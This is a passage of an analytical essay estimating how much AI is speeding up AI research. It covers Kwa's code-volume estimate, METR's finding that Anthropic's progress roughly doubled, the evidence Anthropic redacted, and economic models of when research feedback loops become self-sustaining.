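Suppose the whole job used to take one unit of time. AI speeds up a share *p* of it by a factor of *s*, so this part now takes p/s. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and the overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

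S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 60% of the work 12 times as fast, the new time is 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45 of the original, and the overall speed-up, S, is about 2.2. If AI did its 60% instantly, S would only be 2.5, because the other 40% would remain. Even if AI's part took no time, it would have to be at least 11/12 of the work, or about 92%, for the whole job to go 12 times as fast.

The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. It is METR's formula for researcher uplift with the elasticity of substitution, σ, set to zero. At σ = 1 the formula becomes s raised to the power *p*, and a 12-fold speed-up on 60% of the work gives an uplift of 4.4. The same tool can therefore double a researcher's output or more than quadruple it, depending on how useful extra code is when everything else stays the same.

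### Working back from eight times as much code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to get around this uncertainty by starting with how much code people write instead of how much faster AI makes them at writing it. If Anthropic's staff produce eight times as much code and divide their time sensibly, he can estimate how much more research they are doing.

The total code a researcher writes depends on her speed and on how long she spends coding. The researcher in the earlier example wrote code five times as fast, and at σ = 2 she increased her coding from 20 hours a week to about 33. She therefore wrote 8.3 times as much code, and her uplift was 3. In general, if *M* is the growth in code, *g* the speed-up in coding and *U* the uplift, then

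M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Kwa sets *M* at 8 and assumes that staff spent half their time coding before AI. He then finds the speed-up and uplift that fit each value of σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
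| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes, because two effects offset each other. If extra code is of little use, staff would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If extra code is very useful, they would spend most of their week on it, so a modest speed-up would produce the same amount. Kwa also rules out the lowest values of σ, since he does not believe Anthropic's staff now spend under 17% of their time coding or write code more than 23 times as fast.

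The estimate is much more sensitive to other assumptions. Kwa is very uncertain about the share of time spent coding before AI. At σ = 1, a share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3. AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

A more serious objection is that eight times as many lines may not mean eight times as much working code. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, which is Kwa's rough central figure, output has grown 4.4 times, and the uplift is only about 1.8 to 2.1.

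Kwa replies that wordiness cannot explain most of the growth. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, but as far as he can tell, the newer models did not become much wordier.

That reply does not cover code that works but hardly matters. Kwa's colleagues at METR now generate plenty of it, including a tool that diagrams the dependencies among all the tasks in a project. Staff may also write code because it has become fun, whereas Kwa assumes in his model that they always choose whatever helps research most. If AI makes code 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains after adjusting for that is nearly worthless, useful output has grown only 2.7 times and the uplift at σ = 1 is about 1.6.

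The estimate could be too low because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, although some others at METR disagree with his modelling and his conclusion. A figure around 2 seems reasonable for mid-2026, with a wide margin on both sides. This is the uplift in a researcher's output, and the company's overall pace also depends on compute.

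### How much a withheld model adds

Outsiders can get most of this uplift too, since they can also use AI to write code. The access gap depends on how much more insiders get done with the withheld model than they would with the best public one.

The surveys allow only a crude comparison. In spring 2026, METR's respondents reported that the AI they had multiplied their speed by 3 and the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, while Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by 4. Even if everyone answered accurately, the insiders' advantage could be anywhere from about 1.3x to 2.9x. The two groups also do different jobs and answered different questions, and Anthropic's employees may be inclined to think well of their own product.

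Anthropic's polls allow a closer comparison because they cover one company. Staff reported about 6x with Mythos 5, which the public can use in restricted form as Fable 5, and about 12x with the later internal model. If these figures describe how much faster staff do the tasks they give to AI, and those tasks make up 60% of the job, the overall speed-up under Amdahl's law is 2.0 with Mythos 5 and 2.2 with the later model. Doubling the speed of those tasks would then let staff do only 11% more work overall. At σ = 1, they would do about 50% more.

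Even that comparison mixes the effects of the model and of practice, since staff had several more months to learn to use agents. Practice probably matters a good deal. Fortune reports that only a few people at OpenAI seem comfortable using many agents at once, and that most use them sparingly. Outsiders can learn this skill with public models.

A developer could separate the two effects by randomly assigning some of its teams to the internal model and others to the best public one, then comparing what they achieve over a few months. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies run randomised trials of AI in research, although they concede that these take much more effort than surveys. A trial comparing the two models would be easier to run than METR's, because nobody would have to work without AI.

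## Has a developer's overall rate of progress risen because of its own models?

METR measured Anthropic's progress instead of measuring its staff. If AI speeds up Anthropic's research, its models should improve faster, and this should be visible in Anthropic's own test scores. In its assessment, published on 5 November 2026, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounts for most of the change. This is the closest thing to a public measurement of one developer's progress multiplier.

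### What METR saw at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. As thezvi relays METR's list, Anthropic also provided test scores for unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, counts of code, and its spending on running agents. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic turned down a few data requests.

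Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. The assessment's main scores are therefore Anthropic's own measurements. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up. They were therefore the best people to ask, but much of the evidence METR saw came through them.

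METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also depends on companies continuing to give it access. As Bot Mutiny notes, METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access.

METR did not expect this result, which is some reassurance. METR writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising because new improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. Other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to make up for both. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. Most of the METR staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating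 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some disagreement remained within the team.

### Comparing two slopes

To make an estimate of this kind, one first chooses a baseline period, in this case March 2024 to October 2025. The next step is to plot the models' scores against time and fit one line to the models from before October 2025 and another to those since. The ratio of the slopes is the acceleration:

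acceleration = (points per year since October 2025) ÷ (points per year before)

Then one rules out causes other than AI, above all faster growth in training compute, and attributes what is left.

METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress on the AECI is now 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year, it would now gain 28.5 (between 22.5 and 42 across the interval). At the central estimate, it would have made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

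That interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for uncertainty about how to analyse them. When METR tried other reasonable analysis choices, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lowest figure would mean that Anthropic has hardly accelerated. METR's overall estimate, which also draws on evidence it could not publish, is that progress has sped up by a factor of around 2, though it says it would not be surprised if the truth were closer to 1.3 or 3.

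The estimated acceleration can depend heavily on where the trend line is broken. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it published its own fits. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The later break more than doubled the new slope because that slope then depended on a couple of months and one very good model.

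METR's estimate used half a year more data than Anthropic's two, and it is almost the same as the lower one. In the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview's scores might be a fluke. If they had been, the estimate should have fallen back as later models arrived, so METR's result is evidence against that explanation.

Fitting two straight lines also assumes that the pace changed once, in October 2025, and then stayed constant. In its study of the whole field, Epoch AI found that several kinds of curve fitted each measure well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate. If Anthropic's pace has been rising gradually, a single line through the past year understates its current pace. METR says its estimate may be too low, partly because some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months.

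### Was Anthropic unusually slow before?

A ratio of 1.9 can result from a fast year or a slow baseline. If Anthropic gained 20 points a year before October 2025 but the AECI recorded only 15, then the later rate of 28.5 points a year is only 1.4 times the earlier one.

METR gets the same figure, 1.4, when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, in which case the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case other developers' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

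Todd suggested in the spring that Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index and might have just caught up. Catching up is usually easier than leading, since a follower knows which methods work. If Anthropic was copying known methods in early 2026, it would have moved fast for reasons unrelated to Claude.

Reasoning models arrived in the middle of the baseline period, which makes this worse. Epoch AI found that they brought both a one-off jump and a faster trend. It also warned that several changes came within the same few months, including much heavier use of reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a developer rewards whatever led to success) and more computation spent on each answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic gained 10 points a year for the first 11 months of the baseline and 22 points a year for the last 8, after switching to reasoning models. The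 average is about 15. A new rate of 28.5 would then be 1.9 times the average but only 1.3 times the rate Anthropic had already reached by October 2025.

METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons it may be overestimating the acceleration. This is a good reason to prefer the lower half of METR's range, but it does not explain the whole change, since the acceleration is still 1.4 even in the comparison with all developers.

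### What compute can explain

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still have contributed to progress throughout. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same number of points, then compute that grows by the same factor every year adds about the same number of points every year. This raises the rate of progress equally before and after the acceleration. Compute would cause an acceleration only if it began growing faster, and METR did not find that it had.

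METR looked at a longer period and did not find that training compute was growing faster than it used to, which counts against another early explanation of Mythos Preview. Todd noted that the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggested that it was about five times larger. Anthropic might have brought several years' growth in compute forward into one training run, and would then have had to slow down.

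The finding covers only training compute. A company can also make faster progress by hiring more researchers, giving them more chips for experiments, buying better data or having a good idea. METR saw figures on headcount and on several kinds of compute, so it could take some of this into account. But it did not get to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this planned part of the assessment midway, before METR reached any conclusion about it. Moving chips from safety experiments to capabilities experiments would speed up progress without any help from AI.

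### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but considers this substantially uncertain. It bases the guess partly on elimination, which is a weak method here because ruling out training compute still leaves every other unmeasured cause. It also uses interviews and staff surveys, which it finds consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress but hard to interpret.

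Anthropic has provided the best evidence that people caused some of the faster progress. For its analysis of Mythos Preview, it interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify and concluded that those gains were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". In the same passage, quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic concedes that this is the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly. The AI models available when the researchers did that work were from an older, weaker generation.

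METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Its ratio of 1.9 is an average over a year that includes the jump to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic credits to people. Its 80% figure is AI's share of the acceleration as of October 2026. The two figures therefore don't show that AI produced 80% of the extra progress in the past year.

The 80% can be turned into a progress multiplier. Suppose Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace. The extra pace is 1, of which AI supplies 0.8, so without AI Anthropic would move at 1.2 times its old pace. AI has then multiplied its pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67. In general, if *R* is the acceleration and *a* is the share of the extra pace that comes from AI,

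progress multiplier = R / (R − a(R − 1))

| Acceleration (R) | Multiplier if AI supplies half of the extra pace | Multiplier if AI supplies 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |

These figures leave out the help AI already gave in the baseline period, so the multiplier compared with no AI would be somewhat higher. The slowdown in METR's first trial, in early 2025, suggests this help was small for most of that time.

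If half of Anthropic's progress comes from algorithms and half from compute that grows at its usual rate, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.33 times as fast to make overall progress 1.67 times as fast. Individual researchers' productivity would have to rise by even more, since they share a limited supply of chips for experiments. A productivity uplift of around 2, which seemed reasonable for mid-2026, would fit an overall multiplier of about 1.3 rather than 1.67.

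The discrepancy has several possible explanations. Staff had stronger internal models by October than in June, so their uplift had probably grown. AI may also help Anthropic get more work out of the same chips, which would loosen the limit on experiments. Or METR's guess of 80% may be too high. The evidence fits a multiplier between about 1.2 and 1.7, though the higher figure depends on more assumptions.

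According to METR, most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people. Bot Mutiny reports that AI working on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

### Tasks with clear answers

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that these are tasks a program or another language model can mark. METR says it may be overstating the acceleration if models have not improved as quickly on "messy" tasks. There is good reason to suspect they haven't, because a developer can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but nobody has a marking scheme for whether a research project was worth starting.

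Ramez Naam found that benchmarks greatly overstate what OpenAI's agents can reliably do in real work, but the acceleration could still be real. If the real figure were always one thirty-third of the benchmark figure, both would grow at the same rate. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's results on its own research tasks have been flat, which implies that the gap is widening. But that point concerns OpenAI, and he made it in September, before METR published its findings.

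The AECI could also understate progress. METR mentions evidence that it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Bot Mutiny notes that the benchmarks behind the index are nearing their maximum scores, which could hide recent gains. METR has run into this problem with public models too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

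### What the unreleased models change

The best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising at about 14 to 16 points a year. That measure alone shows no acceleration in 2026.

Anthropic's public models don't settle the matter either. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at them can argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress was the same before and after it. The numbers from the spring fit that account. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its old trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1 point above it, within the normal margin of error.

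A one-time jump in scores becomes easier to distinguish from a lasting increase in their growth rate as time passes. If Anthropic's scores normally rise by 15 points a year, a single extra jump of 6 points would bring the total gain to 21 points after one year, 1.4 times the usual amount, and 36 points after two years, only 1.2 times the usual amount. If the rate instead increased to 28.5 points a year, the total gain would be 28.5 points after one year and 57 after two. The newest models are therefore the most useful evidence, but Anthropic has not released several of them.

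According to thezvi, adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and ruled out the view that there had been only one step. The acceleration was already visible without those models, since Anthropic had published the figure of 1.7, although Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, thinks it is visible only when they are counted. The internal models add evidence that the faster pace lasted.

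If they are included, though, every model needs to be dated in the same way. If someone dates the old models by their release and the new internal ones by the end of training, the new ones appear too early and the slope looks too steep. With a gain of 28.5 points, an error of two months would turn an acceleration of 1.6 into one of 1.9.

The flat public trend also provides a check on the size of Anthropic's acceleration. If Anthropic had been level with the best public model in October 2025 and had then gained 28.5 points in a year while the public frontier gained 15, it would now be 13.5 points ahead, or about eleven months at the public rate. Anthropic has sold Mythos-class models to the public since June, so a good part of such a lead should have shown up as a sharp rise in the best public score, but there was no such rise. Either Anthropic started well behind, as Todd thought, or a point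 on its index represents less progress than a point on Epoch's. Both possibilities suggest that some of the measured acceleration is Anthropic catching up to the frontier.

### What Anthropic has said about its own pace

Anthropic's public statements have moved towards METR's figure over the year. When METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report in May, it criticised the staff survey and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. Six months later, METR concluded that something like this had happened.

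The public version of the August Risk Report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR is right, because the public sentence was accurate but a reader would not have guessed from it that the underlying number might be 1.97.

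In September, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index depends on Claude's judgement of its own work.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast the company moves. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, all the work would get done 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be smaller if Claude mainly leads easy or optional projects, or it could be larger because Claude also helps with projects that people lead.

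Todd, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the trend points to Claude leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and to nearly full automation by the end of that year. The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August passes 50% in February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, which is how new technologies often spread, passes 50% in October 2026.

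Later in September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still did not claim that AI had doubled the pace. thezvi reports the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, put the acceleration at about 1.7 times. The two figures may measure different things, since 1.7 could be the rise in Anthropic's overall pace, with AI accounting for only part of it. Allowing for that, the figures from Anthropic and METR agree fairly well, but they all come from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

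METR published a separate review of the section on automated research in the August Risk Report. It agrees with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy, writing that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

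McCandlish, who oversees that policy, said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood in relation to the policy.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say which conclusions depended on the removed material. According to Bot Mutiny, that material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

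The lack of estimates of algorithmic progress is a serious gap in the evidence. Benchmark scores combine the effects of compute, data, algorithms and luck. A direct record of how much less compute Anthropic needs each year to reach the same result would be a much closer measure of the progress that AI is supposed to have sped up. Outsiders can check, at least roughly, how the AECI scores produce a ratio of 1.9, but they cannot check the inference from that ratio that AI was mostly responsible for the increase.

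McCandlish defended withholding the details on the grounds that they are commercially sensitive and could help rivals, but said, "I accept that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work." He called it a trade-off and said that he thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but that the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

The defence is convincing for details of methods, because a rival that learned which part of training Claude had improved most would know where to look for similar gains. It is less convincing for totals, such as a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency. Rivals would learn from that figure that large gains were possible, but very little about how to get them, and METR has already announced, with Anthropic's permission, that the company's pace has doubled.

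METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to make sense of it as a whole. thezvi takes METR to be implying that this evidence is stronger than the published evidence, but given that uncertainty, it may not be. A reader who trusts METR should therefore move towards its estimate of 2 while keeping the wide range METR put around it.

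### One developer's pace

Even if METR is right about everything, withheld models may not have caused the acceleration. Anthropic finished training the first of Models 2, 3 and 4 only in July, so these models can't explain the faster pace for most of the year, although The Indian Express describes them as the systems behind it. They are mainly products of that pace, though they may well raise it further. From October 2025 until about February 2026, when staff had Mythos Preview, Anthropic was presumably doing most of its work with models much like the ones it sold. Its rivals could have used those too, or their own equivalents.

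METR also studied only Anthropic, so it found a change in one developer's pace, and its figures can't establish whether Anthropic has gained on OpenAI. If OpenAI also made as much progress in the past year as would previously have taken two, Anthropic has gained nothing on it, but if OpenAI made only one year's worth, Anthropic has gained a year's worth.

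## When does faster research feed on itself?

If Anthropic's research pace really has doubled, it could now fall back towards the old rate, stay doubled, or keep rising because each improvement speeds up the search for the next. The argument that withheld models give a compounding advantage holds only if the pace keeps rising. Economists have a standard model of research that shows when each outcome happens.

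### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Let S be a developer's software level, meaning how much capability its algorithms, data and training methods get out of a given amount of hardware. Let R be its research effort. In a simple version of the model, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995,

growth rate of S = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

The constant k only sets the units. λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers rarely make progress twice as fast, because some of them work on the same idea. If λ is 0.6, doubling R makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. β (beta) reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once S has doubled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more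 research effort to keep growing steadily, so β is normally well above zero.

Suppose λ and β are both 1, and hiring and new chips triple a developer's research effort every year. S then triples every year. The developer then gets an AI tool that doubles everyone's output but never improves. Progress is twice as fast at first, but researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so the pace falls to 1.4 times the normal rate after six months and 1.2 times after a year. Eventually S is twice what it would have been, a one-off gain that puts the developer about 7.6 months ahead of its old schedule. Whatever λ and β are, the final head start equals the time the developer's research effort normally takes to double.

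Now suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software gives the developer more or better AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = k · S^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Here are two cases with β at 1 and a first doubling that takes three months:

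| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.23 |
| Tenth doubling | 26 days | 19 months |
| All ten doublings | 17 months | 7.6 years |

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take two and a half years. When λ is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into 23 months. That is impossible, so the equation must fail at some point, for example because software reaches a limit.

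λ is also unlikely to be above 1 if it measures only duplicated work, because a λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. But compounding requires only that λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research effort or *r*, is roughly how many times software doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of software would take 0.93 times as long as the last.

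Full automation is therefore not enough for compounding. When λ is 0.7 in the example, AI does all the research and progress still slows down. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that if machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Nearly all of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were willing to discuss an explosion as if it followed naturally from automating AI research, though academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies.

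### When AI does part of the research

At present AI does only some of the research, so R rises more slowly than S. Suppose R grows as S^θ, where θ (theta) is below 1. Growth then accelerates by itself only if λθ is greater than β. If θ is 0.5, doubling S raises research effort by only 41%. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, λθ is 0.6, so each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. Under full automation, the same λ and β would produce compounding.

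AI can still be a great help below the threshold. If it doubles research effort today, with λ at 1.2, progress is 2.3 times as fast today. And developers keep hiring people and buying chips, which raises R whether or not AI improves. If these outside inputs grow at a steady rate, the pace of software progress eventually settles at

pace with feedback ÷ pace without feedback = 1 / (1 − λθ/β)

The quantity λθ/β is the strength of the feedback loop. Below 1, the loop permanently raises a developer's pace of research by a fixed multiple, doubling it at 0.5 and making it five times as fast at 0.8. At 1 or above, the pace keeps increasing. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" because progress would speed up even if staff, chips and every other outside input stopped growing.

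### Forethought's estimate of the returns

The research organisation Forethought has tried to estimate *r* for AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) build on an earlier Forethought paper, in which Eth and Davidson argued that full automation could set off accelerating progress. Davidson and Houlden imagine that a developer replaces each researcher with 30 AI copies that are equally capable but think 30 times as fast, while the developer's stock of chips stays fixed.

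They count thinking as half of the research input because experiments also need chips. Progress therefore accelerates if half of λ exceeds β. Their middle values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so half of λ is 0.3, slightly more than β, and *r* is 0.3 divided by 0.25, or 1.2.

They reached 1.2 by starting with a historical estimate and adjusting it five times:

| Consideration | Estimate of *r* after including it |
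|---|---|
| Gains in training efficiency as the number of computer-vision researchers grew | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no new scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

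The starting figure comes from Epoch AI's data on image recognition, not on language models. Several of the adjustments rest largely on judgement, and they affect the result more than the data does. If more efficient training did not also allow more capable models, *r* would be about 0.86 even before the last adjustment, and progress would slow.

Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60%. This figure follows from the range they chose for *r*, 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1, the threshold for acceleration.

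They say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ. Historical growth rates don't help much, because when progress is steady, the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ/β. A λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5 gives the same ratio as a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.25. Historical growth rates can therefore suggest whether progress would compound, but not how quickly.

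Their best-known result is a roughly 60% chance that a developer would make at least three years of ordinary AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten years. Most of this speedup comes from a jump at the start. They assume that full automation would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a middle value of 8. If it stayed 8 times as fast, one year would bring eight years of software progress. They attribute half of ordinary AI progress to software, so those eight years equal four years of overall AI progress.

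Compounding adds little to the initial jump in pace in the central case, where every parameter is at its middle value. In their equations, the pace rises by only about another 16% over the first three months, then starts to fall as software nears its limits. The year's total is a little over three years of progress, less than if the initial pace had held. Compounding would matter much more with an *r* near 3.6, but the result does not show that strong compounding is likely. The initial jump also requires 900 times as much research labour, far beyond anything AI provides today.

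AI may also have made many of the easier improvements before it can automate research fully. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that reaches only the low branches picks those apples quickly, but then there is little left for it to pick, and further gains depend on someone building a taller robot. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which AI's boost to software progress starts at 10% and grows over five years, and their broad conclusion stayed the same.

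### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project models the period before full automation in more detail. In its model, AI first automates coding, then research taste (judging which experiments are worth running), and the explosion comes after that.

The AI Futures Project assumes that, in the early stage, the gain from AI coding tools grows roughly exponentially. It measures this gain as uplift minus one, so that no uplift counts as zero. If the gain doubled every six months, an uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months. This uplift speeds up research, which raises effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). More effective compute brings better AI, which speeds up research further.

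The later stages are very sensitive to how much research taste AI gains with each doubling of effective compute, and there is little evidence on this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. But the comparison tested choices at one point in a project, which are easier than deciding which project to start.

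The Project's forecasts have relied heavily on METR's time horizons. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said that a solid trend in coding uplift would be much better evidence. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added estimates of uplift and revenue to the model. Uplift is closer to what the model needs, but the available numbers are mostly staff estimates and counts of code, so the trend is not solid yet.

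In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for full automation of coding by several years. On 10 November 2026, it published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Forecasts that change this much within a year are weak evidence about whether the loop will pass the threshold.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and eight other economists tried to measure how close the loop is to the threshold now. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both recently tripled every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

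When *r* is 1, a developer has to double its research effort after each doubling of efficiency to keep its pace. For progress to accelerate by itself, a model that is 4.5 points better must therefore at least double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

They estimate AI's contribution so far from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gave no clear gain, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which puts the loop's strength a little under 0.6. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

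Even 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point. They also treat the gain in staff productivity as a gain in total research effort, although staff are only one input. And they combine a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

But whether the threshold is met depends on how much the next point adds, which can be more than the average if gains have risen recently. Suppose AI raised productivity to 1.5 times its original level over the first 10 points, and to 4 times over the last 6. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be about 16% per point, which is above the threshold.

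The threshold itself is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 times a year, for the main training run of small models, to 10 times a year for all improvements together. At frontier scale, the estimate for the main training run is 2.5 times a year. If research effort still triples every year, the rates from 2.5 upwards give these thresholds:

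| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research effort (*r*) | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10 times a year, the 9% they estimate would already be enough. But research effort may have been growing faster than they assume. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute it spends on internal coding would count as extra effort, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold.

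Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They said the most uncertain link was how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". The calibration is best read as evidence that nobody has shown the loop to be self-sustaining, not as proof that it is too weak to sustain itself.

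### Spurts that end

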